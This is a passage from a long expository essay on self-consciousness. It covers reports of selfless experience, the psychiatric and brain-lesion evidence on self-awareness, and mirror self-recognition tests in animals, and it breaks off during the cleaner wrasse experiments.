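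In another experiment, described by Marchetti, eight highly experienced meditators weakened their sense of self on request while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded electrical activity at their scalps. The experimenters distinguished three aspects of selfhood. To weaken the "Me", the meditators tried to feel open space without a body. To weaken the "I", they slowed their thoughts and stopped judging their experiences. To weaken the "Self", the sense of being present as a witness, they tried to reach a waking state like a dream without content, with no access to the world and no first-person perspective.

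The last instruction asks meditators to lose awareness of the world along with the witness, so even following it perfectly could not show that the witness can disappear while awareness of the world remains. Because the instructions also tell the meditators what to experience, their reports of experiencing it need independent support. The brain recordings could supply some, but only if researchers already know which activity belongs to which aspect of selfhood. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts (2025), in *Self, Me, or I?*, associate the "Self" with synchronised activity at the front of the scalp, the "Me" with the right rear and the "I" with the left rear. They report that the "Self" is the strongest of the three in most psychiatric and neurological disorders, with schizophrenia and vegetative states as the exceptions. This may mean that the witness is the most robust part of selfhood, or that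 the activity at the front supports wakeful experience in general.

Another worry is that many meditators learn from teachers and texts that the self is an illusion, which Millière concedes may shape how they describe their states. Berkovich-Ohana, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues (2020), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Neurophenomenology*, nevertheless recommend meditators as participants, because they have practised attending to experience without judging it. They contrast "thin" methods, such as questionnaires, with "thick" ones, such as long interviews about a single episode. Questionnaires are quick and easy to compare with brain recordings, but they limit people to the researcher's categories. Interviews capture more detail but are slow and hard to combine. They are worth the trouble here because so much depends on what people mean by "no self".

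### Remembering an experience without a self

Even in careful interviews, people describe the experience only after it has happened. Metzinger pointed out in *Being No One* that someone who reports a selfless state from autobiographical memory treats it as an episode in their own life. He thought such a report involves a "performative self-contradiction", because it denies something the speaker assumes in making it.

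Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, present and then reply to an argument against trusting reports of selfless experience. According to the argument, a person can accurately remember an experience as her own only if she was self-conscious when she had it. If an experience involved no self-consciousness, nobody could accurately remember it as her own, so any report of it must be at least partly false. Even if the argument is sound, selfless experiences could still occur, but no one could reliably tell us about them.

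A report of experience without a sense of self need not contradict itself. Millière and Newen imagine a meditator called Mary who says "I was no longer conscious of myself". She could equally say "Mary was no longer conscious of Mary", which is coherent. People who say "There was no me" presumably mean that the sense of self was missing, since somebody was there to have the experience. For this reason, some put "I" in quotation marks or explain that they are using the word only in hindsight.

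But Mary's memory must still present the episode as hers, and it isn't obvious how it could if she had no sense of self during the episode. Millière and Newen answer that the brain stores a sparse outline of an event and fills it in during recall, using general knowledge. It can add the information that the event happened to *her* at this later stage. People who picture their own first steps, for example, may have built the scene from what their parents told them. R.B.'s case is better evidence, because his memories didn't feel like his even though the original experiences were presumably normal. This suggests that the sense of ownership in a memory can differ from that in the original experience, so a memory could have one even if the experience didn't.

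A critic can ask what would prompt the brain to add the owner if the outline doesn't include one. Millière and Newen suggest that the brain checks where a scene came from. People can usually remember imagining a scene, so when the brain finds no trace of this, it treats the scene as something the person lived through. The surrounding events help too. One psilocybin user described losing his ego "one part at a time" and then getting it back as memories and the idea of time returned. He could infer from what came before and after that the experience in between was his.

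This reply refutes the claim that reports of selfless states must be wrong, but it gives little reason to think they are right. If recall can add a sense of self to a memory, it can presumably remove one too. Someone who forgets a door's colour doesn't remember a colourless door. Similarly, a person who remembers no sense of self may have had one and failed to store it, particularly after taking a drug that disrupts thinking. Day and Zahavi found many people who said they could not properly describe, understand or even remember what had happened. One remembered losing the ego only "as a pale fact, not a reality".

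Millière and Newen say that the burden of proof is on those who distrust the reports. That would be fair if the dispute were about something conspicuous. But the self-awareness phenomenologists have in mind is supposed to be so unobtrusive that people overlook it while reading a novel, so a report made after a chaotic quarter of an hour is weak evidence that it was absent. The reports are better evidence about more noticeable kinds of self-consciousness. If a person says she had no body and no idea where she was, there is less reason to think she failed to notice a sense of her body and location.

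Asking people during the experience would avoid some of these problems, and the researchers who studied 5-MeO-DMT in ceremonies recommend sampling experience in real time. But a participant who presses a button must remember, in some sense, that she agreed to press it, so people might be unable to signal from a state with no self at all.

One can also accept the reports without taking them literally. Narayanan (2022), in *Self model and selflessness*, argues that in a selfless experience the self's relation to the rest of the world changes, but the self doesn't dissolve. This removes the contradiction, but the experience is no longer an example of consciousness without a self.

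### Ownership without agency

Psychiatric patients can describe their condition while they are in it, so their reports depend less on memory. In these cases, the main defence of an ever-present self relies on the difference between *agency*, the sense of producing an action or thought, and *ownership*, the sense that it is one's own. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels her own arm move but doesn't feel that she is moving it. Many theorists have explained thought insertion in the same way. On this account, the patient has lost the sense of producing certain thoughts, so she attributes them to somebody else, but she is disturbed by them because she is still aware of them as occurring in her own mind.

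But loss of agency can't be the whole explanation of thought insertion. Everyone has uninvited thoughts, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to resist them, but they don't usually conclude that the thoughts are someone else's. One patient with thought insertion granted that she might think exactly that herself, "but the feeling isn't the same". The philosophers Jean-Rémy Martin and Elisabeth Pacherie conclude that she lacked the sense of ownership.

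Another possibility is that inserted thoughts come with an extra feeling of strangeness. A woman who returns from a year abroad may find her own kitchen strange even if it never gave her a special feeling of being hers. Millière notes that if this explanation is correct, we need not suppose that ordinary thoughts come with a feeling of ownership. Either some experiences lack the feeling or it may never have existed, and both possibilities count against the claim that every experience has a distinctive feeling of being one's own.

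Depersonalisation is a harder case for the defence by agency. People with this condition feel detached from their bodies, sensations or emotions, though unlike FB they know that this is only how things seem. One patient felt chest pains that seemed to belong to someone else. People don't normally feel that they produce their chest pains, so a lost sense of agency can't explain why these seemed foreign.

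A defender can still say that the patient owned the pain in a thinner sense, that of for-me-ness, because it hurt the patient and not the doctor. Some patients' words support this. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts quote one, Kean, who writes of thoughts, emotions and actions that "none of them belong to me anymore". Yet Kean also describes a painful emptiness "that only I can feel". Kean's experiences still appeared to Kean even though they no longer seemed to be Kean's own.

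Kean also uses "I" and "me" without difficulty, and so does the patient with the chest pains. Phenomenologists think that people base their thoughts about themselves on the way their experiences appear to them. If so, the basis can't be a feeling that their experiences are their own, because these patients lack that feeling and can still think about themselves as themselves.

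## Whether self-awareness has brain systems of its own

Kean and the patient with the chest pains could describe what they had lost, but we can't tell from their descriptions what normally produces it. Researchers can look for the source by recording people's brains while they think about themselves, and by testing what people can still do after an injury.

### What each view predicts

If reflective self-consciousness has its own machinery, some injury should remove it and spare perception, just as some injuries impair only face recognition. If it is ordinary consciousness directed at oneself, the same process should make people conscious of a red light and of themselves, so damage to that process should impair both. Higher-order theorists should expect an injury to whatever makes people aware of their own mental states to impair conscious vision too. If every experience contains a minimal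 self-awareness, disturbing the basic signals by which an organism registers itself should impair perception.

| View | Finding that would support it | Finding it would struggle to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Special case of consciousness | Damage to one process impairs awareness of the world and of oneself | Representations of oneself become conscious by a process of their own |
| Self-model added to a world-model | Experience of the world survives the loss of the self-model | Experience of the world always disappears with the self-model |
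| Consciousness depends on awareness of one's own states | Conscious vision fades when the system behind that awareness fails | Conscious vision stays normal without that system |
| Already part of consciousness | Disturbed self-signals make perception worse | Perception stays normal without any self-signals |
| Capacity of its own | Self-awareness disappears and perception survives | Self-awareness never disappears by itself |

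The table gives Metzinger's version of the self-model view. Damasio expects experience of the world to disappear along with the core self. Some of the other predictions are also hard to refute. Crick and Koch could explain a patient who had lost only self-awareness in the same way as one who had lost only colour vision, and Zahavi and Kriegel don't tie for-me-ness to any particular brain signal.

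Recordings and injuries also provide different kinds of evidence. A brain area may become active whenever people think about themselves even if they could do so without it, just as a car's brake lights come on whenever it slows down, though it would still slow down without them. Only an injury to the area, or some other interference with it, can show that people need it to think about themselves.

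### Judging one's own character

In most imaging studies of the self, people rate how well personality traits describe them while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in the blood supply to different parts of their brains. Activity rises in the *cortical midline structures*, the areas where the two hemispheres face each other. Musholt notes that this happens with sounds as well as pictures, and in tasks that involve memory, faces or emotion. These areas overlap with the default network, a set of regions that are more active when people rest than when they do a demanding task.

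Musholt gives several reasons to doubt that these results reveal a brain system for the self. People are very familiar with themselves, so an area that responds to their own traits may be responding to anything familiar. Judging whether a trait fits also takes memory and evaluation, which people use in judging others too. Pengmin Qin and Georg Northoff tried to separate these factors in a meta-analysis of many studies. Much of the midline responded to familiar people as well as to oneself, or responded to the act of judging. Only the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area near the front of the midline, seemed to respond specifically to oneself, and the original studies lacked some of the controls needed to be sure.

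Something can also count as "self-related" because of a very superficial link. Marchetti describes an experiment in which people learned pairings such as "You are a triangle; your mother is a circle; a stranger is a square." They were then faster and more accurate at checking pairings that involved their own shape. A triangle doesn't become part of anyone's self in a few minutes, so a special response to something linked with oneself needn't come from a system that represents oneself as oneself.

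Musholt's main objection is that people must already have a concept of themselves to rate their own traits, so these experiments test thinking about oneself rather than having a point of view. The ratings may not even draw on anything specific to the first person. A woman learns whether she is generous partly from her past actions and what her friends tell her, as she would learn it about somebody else. The objection seems right, so the midline findings provide almost no evidence about pre-reflective self-consciousness. They are relevant to the dispute over reflective self-consciousness, but the experiments test only one kind of it.

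In one study Musholt reviews, Adrianna Jenkins and Jason Mitchell asked people about their personalities, their current mental states and their bodies. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain along the midline, was more active in all three cases than when people judged someone else. But when people thought about their current mental states, activity also rose in the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain, and in the medial parietal cortex. Earlier studies had linked both areas to working out what other people think.

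This overlap supports Carruthers's claim that people use mindreading to know their own minds, and Newen and Montemayor also expected the overlap. Nichols and Stich can accept it, because they never denied that people use their general knowledge of minds to *reason* about themselves, and answering a question in a scanner tends to involve reasoning. The monitor they propose might also have contributed without making a visible difference. An ordinary fMRI scan measures tissue in blocks a few millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons, so two mechanisms could lie side by side in one active area.

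### Absorbed in a task

Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach (2006) scanned nine people during demanding perceptual tasks and during self-reflection. According to Scientific American, they found a "complete segregation" between the two patterns of activity. Introspection activated prefrontal areas, while the perceptual tasks activated a network further back. *Lost in Thought* (2006), an article from the researchers' own Weizmann Institute, adds that areas related to the self were vigorously suppressed, not merely inactive, when a task demanded full attention.

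If people consciously perceive things while the brain areas they use to think about themselves are suppressed, reflective self-consciousness can't be necessary for experience. This is consistent with Crick and Koch's view, with Metzinger's idea that a world-model can run without a self-model, and with people's reports of being lost in a film. The result would count against higher-order theories only if the suppressed areas produce the thoughts that make perceptions conscious. Rosenthal distinguishes those thoughts from introspection, so he can say that they occur elsewhere in the brain.

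The result doesn't show that every form of self-consciousness was absent. *Specifying the self* (Christoff and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes thinking about oneself from what it calls self-specifying processes, which mark out the self as subject and agent by separating it from non-self. One example is matching movements with the sensations they cause, as when a baby grasps a toy. A person absorbed in a task still moves her eyes and hands, so this matching presumably continues, and a phenomenologist can say that it is enough for a thin self-awareness.

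The suppression may also show only that the volunteers had stopped daydreaming, since people often daydream about themselves. Christoff and colleagues define the default network partly as one that becomes less active whenever people attend to a demanding external task. On any of these readings, the experiment gives good evidence that people can perceive without reflecting on themselves, which few theorists deny.

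### Realising that one is dreaming

In an ordinary dream, people see streets and faces but rarely reflect on the state they are in. Comparing ordinary dreams with lucid ones, in which people know that they are dreaming, should show what changes in the brain when reflection returns to an already vivid experience. Researchers can tell that a dream has become lucid before the dreamer wakes up. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most lucid dreams occur, the body's muscles are slack but the eyes can move. Experienced lucid dreamers agree in advance to look left, right, left and right again as soon as they realise that they are dreaming, and electrodes near the eyes record the signal.

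For *Neural correlates of dream lucidity*, Dresler and colleagues (2012) had four such people sleep in an fMRI scanner. Only one produced lucid dreams long enough to analyse, two in total. Compared with the same person's ordinary REM sleep, activity rose strongly in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, including the precuneus, at the back of the midline. *Volitional components of consciousness vary across wakefulness, dreaming and lucid dreaming*, a later review, explains why this pattern is suggestive. In ordinary REM sleep the visual association areas and the amygdala are very active, which may account for vivid and emotional dreams, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex are much less active, which may account for the dreamer's lack of insight.

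That review also cites an EEG study that found more fast activity, at around 40 cycles a second, over the front of the head in lucid dreams. This finding has not held up. Demirel, Gott and colleagues (2024) explain in *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming* that small electrical spikes just before each eye movement can produce such a signal, and lucid dreamers move their eyes more. They devised a way to remove the spikes, applied it to 44 recordings of 26 dreamers from five laboratories, and found few robust differences at the scalp between lucid and ordinary REM sleep.

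Demirel and colleagues did find differences when they estimated where in the brain the signals came from. During lucid dreams, activity between 12 and 30 cycles a second was weaker in areas on the right that included the temporoparietal junction, and slower rhythms were more closely coordinated across the brain. Around the time of the dreamers' eye signals, faster activity rose in areas that included the right precuneus. These results need to be repeated, because the researchers did not choose frequencies or regions in advance and one dreamer supplied thirteen of the recordings. The precuneus also appeared in Dresler's results, but those came from only one person.

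Even a firm result would be hard to interpret. Lucid dreamers have to remember the instructions and make the eye signals, and some of Demirel's also counted or clenched their hands in the dream. Any of these tasks could produce extra brain activity. Ordinary dreams also usually include a self, who might walk down a street and feel afraid. Lucidity adds the thought "I am dreaming", which is as much about the dream being unreal as about oneself. We can therefore learn something about reflection by comparing lucid and ordinary dreams, but less about self-consciousness in particular.

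Supporters of a separate capacity can point to the extra brain areas active in lucid dreaming. Newen and Montemayor can reply that the change could be in general alertness, directed at the dreamer's own state. Separating the two explanations would require comparing lucid dreamers with equally alert dreamers who did not know they were dreaming.

### Judging one's own seeing

The clearest case of an injury that impairs a form of self-monitoring but spares perception comes from Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*. They tested seven people whose surgery for tumours or epilepsy had damaged the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, and compared them with 11 people with temporal lobe damage and 19 without brain damage.

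On each of 200 trials, two circles filled with dots appeared for 0.7 seconds. Participants chose the circle with more dots and then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program made the difference in dots smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after every mistake, so everyone got about 65% right. To reach that level, the people with prefrontal damage needed an average difference of 3.7 dots, and the healthy people needed 3.5. By this measure, the injury had hardly affected how well they saw.

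Prefrontal damage made patients worse at telling when they were right. Fleming and colleagues measured this with the ratio from Nicholson's experiments on confidence, on which 1 is ideal. The healthy group averaged 0.88, the group with temporal damage 0.84 and the group with prefrontal damage 0.46. All three groups were about equally confident overall, but the prefrontal patients' confidence didn't rise and fall with their accuracy as it should have.

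When the same patients had to say which of two words they had seen on a list, their ratio was 1.04, about as good as anyone's. So they had lost a way of assessing what they saw, not a general awareness of themselves. This is hard to explain if a single inner monitor serves the whole mind. It fits better with the separate monitors for perceptions and beliefs that Nichols and Stich tentatively proposed. Carruthers can also explain it. Fleming and colleagues suggest that people may use different cues, such as how quickly they answered, to judge their confidence in different tasks. If the injury deprived the mindreading system of cues about seeing but not about remembering, the system itself could be intact.

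The evidence comes from only seven patients, whose injuries extended into other prefrontal areas, and the difference between them and the temporal group was borderline. Judging one's seeing may also be harder than judging one's memory, and even the healthy people had a lower average on the dots. Fleming and colleagues say that a double dissociation is still needed, and research on monkeys may eventually supply the other half of it. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) found that macaques needed a different prefrontal area, higher up and further to the side, to judge their own memory.

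Dehaene and colleagues claim that information can be globally available without accurate self-monitoring, and these patients come close to showing this. But being a poor judge of whether one has counted dots correctly is much less than a loss of self-consciousness. A patient who answers "I'm fairly sure I saw more on the left" attributes both a perception and a degree of confidence to herself, even if the confidence is misplaced.

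### Conscious vision and the prefrontal cortex

The same patients matter for higher-order theories. Brown, Lau and LeDoux suggested that conscious experience and judgements of confidence share prefrontal mechanisms. If so, damage that halves the accuracy of someone's confidence might also dim their experience. The patients' ability to choose the right circle doesn't rule this out, because people with blindsight can also choose correctly. Fleming and colleagues did not ask how clearly the patients saw the dots, but they mention an earlier study that asked a similar question about images made hard to see by another image. In that study, people with prefrontal damage reported seeing less, and the link was strongest for damage to the left anterior prefrontal cortex. A higher-order theorist would predict this, although those patients still had visual experiences.

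Recordings from healthy people are less encouraging for the theory. *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention* (Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that some of the frontal activity once thought to mark consciousness comes from people reporting what they see, and that frontal areas can help control behaviour unconsciously.

The largest recent test is by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that tests rival theories of consciousness against each other. In 2025 it published brain recordings from 256 people who looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols. Activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected which category people were looking at, but gave only limited information about other things they could plainly see, such as the direction a face was turned. The researchers generally did not find the burst of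 prefrontal activity that the global workspace theory predicts when an image disappears. They also found evidence against the rival theory, which places consciousness further back in the brain.

The experiment wasn't designed to test higher-order theories, and its results matter more for some than for others. On Lau's theory the brain only marks a signal as real, so the mark wouldn't have to include which way a face was turned. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts do have to describe what the person sees. If they occur in the prefrontal cortex, activity there should contain more detail than Cogitate found, unless the recordings were too coarse to show it. But Rosenthal's argument doesn't depend on where the thoughts occur. The result is compatible with the special-case view, because Crick and Koch's assumption requires only a common mechanism, which could be at the front or the back of the brain.

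### A man without the supposed self areas

In 1980 a man known as R had a viral brain infection that destroyed much of the tissue that neuroscientists have proposed as the basis of self-awareness. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues estimate in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (2012) that he lost about 90% of the insula, which receives signals from inside the body, and 99% of the anterior cingulate cortex. He also lost much of the medial prefrontal cortex, especially on the right, and both hippocampi, without which people can't form lasting memories of events. His brainstem, thalamus and most of the back of his cortex survived. When Philippi and colleagues tested him, he was 57 and had normal intelligence.

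Experimenters secretly put black eye shadow on the patient's nose while seeming to brush something off it. Fifteen minutes later, in front of a mirror, he wiped it off and said, "I wonder how that got there?" He recognized himself in every photograph that included him, even those from decades he couldn't remember, and never mistook anyone else for himself. As people normally do, he found the experimenter's tickling more ticklish than his own. He could also judge how much he controlled a moving box on a screen. When asked to describe what it was like to be him, he said, "Normal person with a bad memory".

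When the researchers cropped the same photographs to show only the face, R recognised himself in only 8 of 16, though he had extensive damage to areas that may help with faces in general. He had also lost his sense of smell without knowing it. He couldn't smell a lemon while blindfolded, but when he took off the blindfold and saw it, he said that he could, and explained that "sight makes things easier". Carruthers would say that R, like Gazzaniga's patient who said he was going to get a Coke, inferred his own mental state from the available evidence and got it wrong.

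R's case is strong evidence that people can be self-aware without the areas he had lost. The perigenual area, the best candidate in Qin and Northoff's analysis for a region specific to the self, is part of the anterior cingulate. R had almost none of his anterior cingulate left and could still think about himself. The perigenual area may be active when people think about themselves without being necessary for it. R's brain may have reorganised itself after the infection, but his carers said that he seemed basically self-aware within two weeks. Philippi and colleagues also point out that if other regions could take over, the lost ones weren't strictly necessary.

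R's case gives weaker support to any particular alternative. Philippi and colleagues conclude that self-awareness depends on interactions between widely spread regions, including the brainstem, the thalamus and the back of the midline. Antonio Damasio is one of them, and his theory gives the brainstem the most basic role. R's case couldn't have refuted that theory, because his brainstem was undamaged. It also doesn't show that a person can perceive without being self-aware, or the reverse, because he largely kept both capacities. A defender of separate machinery for self-awareness can say that it lies in the surviving areas or is spread too widely for one injury to destroy. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts list other cases consistent with this, in which self-consciousness survived severe damage, including the surgical removal of a whole hemisphere. But surviving so much damage makes self-awareness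 look less like face recognition, which a fairly small injury can remove.

Other patients seem to show that self-awareness does depend on particular brain areas, but clinicians who write of reduced self-awareness often mean that a patient doesn't realise what is wrong with him. *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders*, a review, describes a person whose self-awareness remained poor after a stroke in the right anterior cingulate, one of the areas R had lost. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* links poor awareness of one's own cognitive difficulties to damage at the side of the prefrontal cortex. R didn't realise that he couldn't smell, yet he clearly knew that he was the person being asked. A patient can be wrong about many of his own abilities and still have the awareness of himself that he expresses by saying "I".

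### Self-knowledge without a remembered past

R's amnesia had also left his picture of himself out of date. His mother, his sister and the researchers who had known him for two decades all described him as outgoing, but he rated himself as introverted, which is how his family remembered him from before the infection. His answers hardly changed over a year. This might suggest that people need to remember recent events to know what they are like now.

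The case of K.C., the patient who could not relive any episode from his past, suggests otherwise. His personality had changed after a motorcycle accident. When Tulving asked him to rate his own traits, his answers agreed well with his mother's description of his changed personality, although he couldn't recall anything he had done since the accident. He had apparently learned what he was like without being able to remember learning it. K.C. also did as well as healthy people on tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings.

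So the ability to relive one's past isn't necessary for knowing one's own character or for understanding other minds. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts also report that people with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease can often still describe their appearance, personality and relationships. This supports Tulving's claim that reliving is a separate capacity from knowing, but it also makes reliving a poor candidate for the basis of self-consciousness as a whole, since K.C. could think "I am fairly quiet" without it. The finding is compatible with the view that self-consciousness is a special case of consciousness, because K.C. could still attend to facts about himself in the way he attended to other facts.

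### Heartbeats and faint images

None of these patients' cases is a test of the thin kind of self-awareness, which nobody expects to find in the brain areas people use to judge their own character. Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues think this kind depends on signals from the internal organs. The heart and the gut produce their own rhythms and constantly send signals to the brain. These signals could give the brain a stable point of reference for the organism, from which a first-person perspective could develop. They argue that signals from the limbs couldn't do this by themselves, because completely paralysed people get no feedback from movement and are still conscious.

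Like Zahavi and Kriegel, Tallon-Baudry and colleagues argue that a process doesn't have a point of view just because it occurs in someone, since much of what the brain does is unconscious. They conclude that the brain has to combine what a person sees with something that represents the one who sees it.

In their group's main experiment, 17 people looked for a very faint striped pattern while sensors recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. The researchers measured how strongly the brain responded to each heartbeat in the moments before the pattern appeared. Compared with rest, the response was stronger before trials on which people saw the pattern and weaker before trials on which they missed it. The difference came from the right inferior parietal lobule, towards the back and side of the brain, and from the ventral anterior cingulate. Blood pressure and breathing didn't differ between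 the two kinds of trial, and changes in the general excitability of the cortex couldn't explain the result. The effect on seeing was as large as the effect of directing people's attention to the right place.

This is the brain finding that best fits the view that a basic self-awareness is part of seeing. It also fits Damasio's long-held view that experience depends on maps of the body's state. But the finding is only a correlation. The researchers did not change the heartbeat signals to see whether vision changed with them, so some other variation in the brain's state could have affected both. Also, R had lost nearly all of the anterior cingulate, one of the two areas involved, and could still see perfectly well. The parietal area may be enough, or the response in the cingulate may reflect something that usually accompanies good detection without causing it.

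The experiment also can't show that people are aware of themselves when they see the pattern. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues say that the signals from the heart play a purely mechanical role and don't need to be felt. Metzinger could therefore treat the signals as part of an unconscious map of the body, and Crick and Koch could treat them as one more influence, alongside attention, on whether a sight becomes conscious. Musholt could accept the whole theory and still say that the signals give people a point of view without representing it as theirs.

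## What mirror and memory tests show about animals

Animals can't say whether they think of themselves as themselves, so researchers have to infer it from their behaviour. Most have used mirrors. A monkey that threatens its own reflection is much like the man with the photograph, since it sees itself but apparently doesn't realise whom it is seeing. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published an experiment testing whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror.

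### Gallup's mark test

Gallup's 1977 article *Self-Recognition in Primates* describes how he kept each chimpanzee alone in a small cage in front of a full-length mirror for ten days. According to *Simian Selves*, a history of the test, there were four chimpanzees, all born in the wild. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would with a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves while they groomed parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see, picked food from their teeth, blew bubbles and made faces.

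Gallup was convinced, but he expected other scientists to want more than his impressions. He anaesthetised the chimpanzees, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and on the opposite ear. He had tested the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't smell or feel it. Once the chimpanzees had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked places before and after he brought the mirror back. They touched them more than 25 times as often with the mirror there. Some also looked at their fingers afterwards and sniffed them.

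Gallup observed the chimpanzees first without the mirror and then with it, so they might have touched their faces more the second time only because the anaesthetic was wearing off. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) mentions this objection, and a later study that answered it, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*. Gallup's own control also partly answers it. He anaesthetised and marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When shown one, they ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another chimpanzee.

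Macaque monkeys failed the mirror test. Gallup gave them up to 21 days with a mirror before he marked them, and they never used it to examine themselves. He later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months, with the same result. Monkeys do learn to turn round and look at the real thing when they see food or a person in a mirror, but they don't seem to learn that the monkey in the mirror is them.

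Gallup concluded that people and great apes can direct their consciousness outwards or inwards, and that monkeys may be able to direct theirs only outwards. This resembles Crick and Koch's view, since the inward kind is the same consciousness directed at oneself. However, Gallup thought that an animal must already have a sense of its own identity before it can turn its attention on itself or recognise a reflection as its own, and that monkeys lack this sense.

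The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a chimpanzee touching the red mark knows the body in the mirror is its own. It doesn't show inward consciousness, which for Gallup meant awareness of having experiences, because an animal could find paint on its forehead without noticing that it sees or feels anything.

Gallup also found that chimpanzees raised in isolation did not recognise themselves, and that wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often in the test. He then took three more isolated chimpanzees and housed two of them together for three months. Those two began to show signs of recognising themselves, but the third, which stayed alone, did not. Gallup saw this as support for an old idea in sociology, that people learn to think about themselves by seeing themselves as others see them. The result also fits the theories of Graziano and Carruthers, which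 both connect awareness of oneself with the understanding of others. But this experiment used only three animals, and Gallup admitted that isolation might have damaged their general ability to learn.

### Which animals pass

The test became popular because its procedure is simple and its result is yes or no, according to the review *Conscious birds*, and researchers have since tried it on many species. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, by Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), lists the pass rates for the animals with the best claims to mirror self-recognition. The doubts in the table come mostly from *Mirror self-recognition*, a 2015 critical review by Anderson and Gallup.

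| Animal | Share that passed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | About 40% of 97 | Few; many laboratories have repeated the result |
| Orangutan | 50% of 6 | Small numbers, though others have repeated the result |
| Gorilla | About 30% of 15 | Several careful studies found no recognition |
| Bottlenose dolphin | All 4 | Dolphins can't touch a mark, so researchers judge how they turn |
| Asian elephant | 1 of 3 | The elephant that passed failed a second test |
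| Magpie | 2 of 5 | A 2020 attempt to repeat the result found no evidence |

Most chimpanzees in these studies failed, and age seems to be one reason. When Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested 92 captive chimpanzees, only one of the 46 aged two to six recognised itself. Success was most common between the ages of eight and fifteen. One chimpanzee's failure is therefore weak evidence about its species, and it would be odd to conclude that the chimpanzees that failed lack a sense of self that their cage-mates have.

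Gorillas have produced the most puzzling results of the apes. Koko, a gorilla that had learned signs from American Sign Language, touched her marked face almost 50 times in front of a mirror, but most other gorillas have ignored the mark. Gorillas avoid staring at each other, so one team gave two zoo gorillas angled mirrors that let them avoid their own gaze. They still ignored the marks on their heads, although they examined similar marks on their wrists. Gibbons and siamangs failed the mark test even when the mark was cake icing. Some marmosets with chocolate cream on their heads tried to lick it off the mirror.

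The most recent claim is about beluga whales. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed 2001 recordings of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two of them, Natasha and her daughter Maris, did things at the mirror that they rarely or never did at a clear panel, such as blowing bubbles and biting them. Trainers then marked these two with black lipstick, and a whale passed if it turned the marked place towards the mirror. Maris passed none of her tests. Natasha passed one of the 13 that the researchers could analyse, in which the mark was behind her right ear. She kept that side towards the mirror for 85% of her time there, up from 35% before she was marked. With so many tests, one success may have been luck. When Natasha looked at the mirror with one eye, she also usually used the right, which would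 have turned that side towards it anyway. The bubble play seems better evidence than the mark test, but a whale might enjoy watching bubbles in a mirror without knowing whose they are.

In *Self-Recognition in Animals*, Gallup and Anderson (2020) find convincing evidence of self-recognition only in humans and some great apes. They ask for repeated studies, preferably in different laboratories, a reasonable number of animals that pass, and further experiments to rule out other explanations. These demands are fair, and the evidence for elephants and magpies doesn't meet them yet. But researchers have tested too few of either species to conclude that they can't recognise themselves.

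### Teaching an animal to pass

In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner reported that pigeons, after training, pecked at marks on their own bodies that they could see only in a mirror. Other researchers failed to repeat the result, according to de Waal. The evidence that training can work is better for monkeys. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues strapped rhesus monkeys into chairs in front of a mirror, aimed an irritating laser at their faces, and gave them food for touching the spot. After up to 38 days and thousands of trials, the monkeys touched marks on their faces that they saw in the mirror.

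Anderson and Gallup call this a simulation of self-recognition. They compare it to giving someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the score but not the intelligence. They point out that the monkeys also touched laser spots on the wall, as if their faces were just another surface on which a spot meant food. They also require that an animal in a mark test know nothing about the mark beforehand, whereas these monkeys had learned what to do with it.

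The criticism is reasonable, but not all learning can disqualify an animal. Chimpanzees need days with a mirror before they recognize themselves, and Gallup notes that people who gain their sight through an operation at first react to their reflection as if it were someone else. An animal that has learned whose body it is looking at, and not just a response, should use the mirror in new ways, as Gallup's chimpanzees did when they looked at their teeth. Chang's monkeys did look at their bodies and pull at their hair in front of the mirror, but Anderson and Gallup found these actions simple and stereotyped compared with what chimpanzees do.

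In a 2017 study, the same group reported that monkeys spontaneously recognised themselves after learning to match precisely what they saw in a mirror with the felt position of their own bodies. If other laboratories can repeat this, monkeys may normally lack only a link between sight and bodily feeling, rather than a sense of identity.

### The cleaner wrasse

The strangest results come from the cleaner wrasse, a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda's group in Osaka reported in 2019 that three of four fish had passed a mark test. De Waal, Gallup and Anderson objected, and the group replied with further experiments in 2022.

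Each fish first lived with a mirror for a week. For about three days it fought its reflection mouth to mouth. Then it behaved oddly in front of the mirror, dashing along it or shaking its head, and after that it mostly looked at its reflection. One night the researchers anaesthetised the fish and injected a brown dot under the skin of its throat, where it could see the dot only in the mirror. The dot looked like a parasite that the species eats. A fish has no hands, so the researchers counted how often it scraped its throat on a rock or the bottom of the tank.

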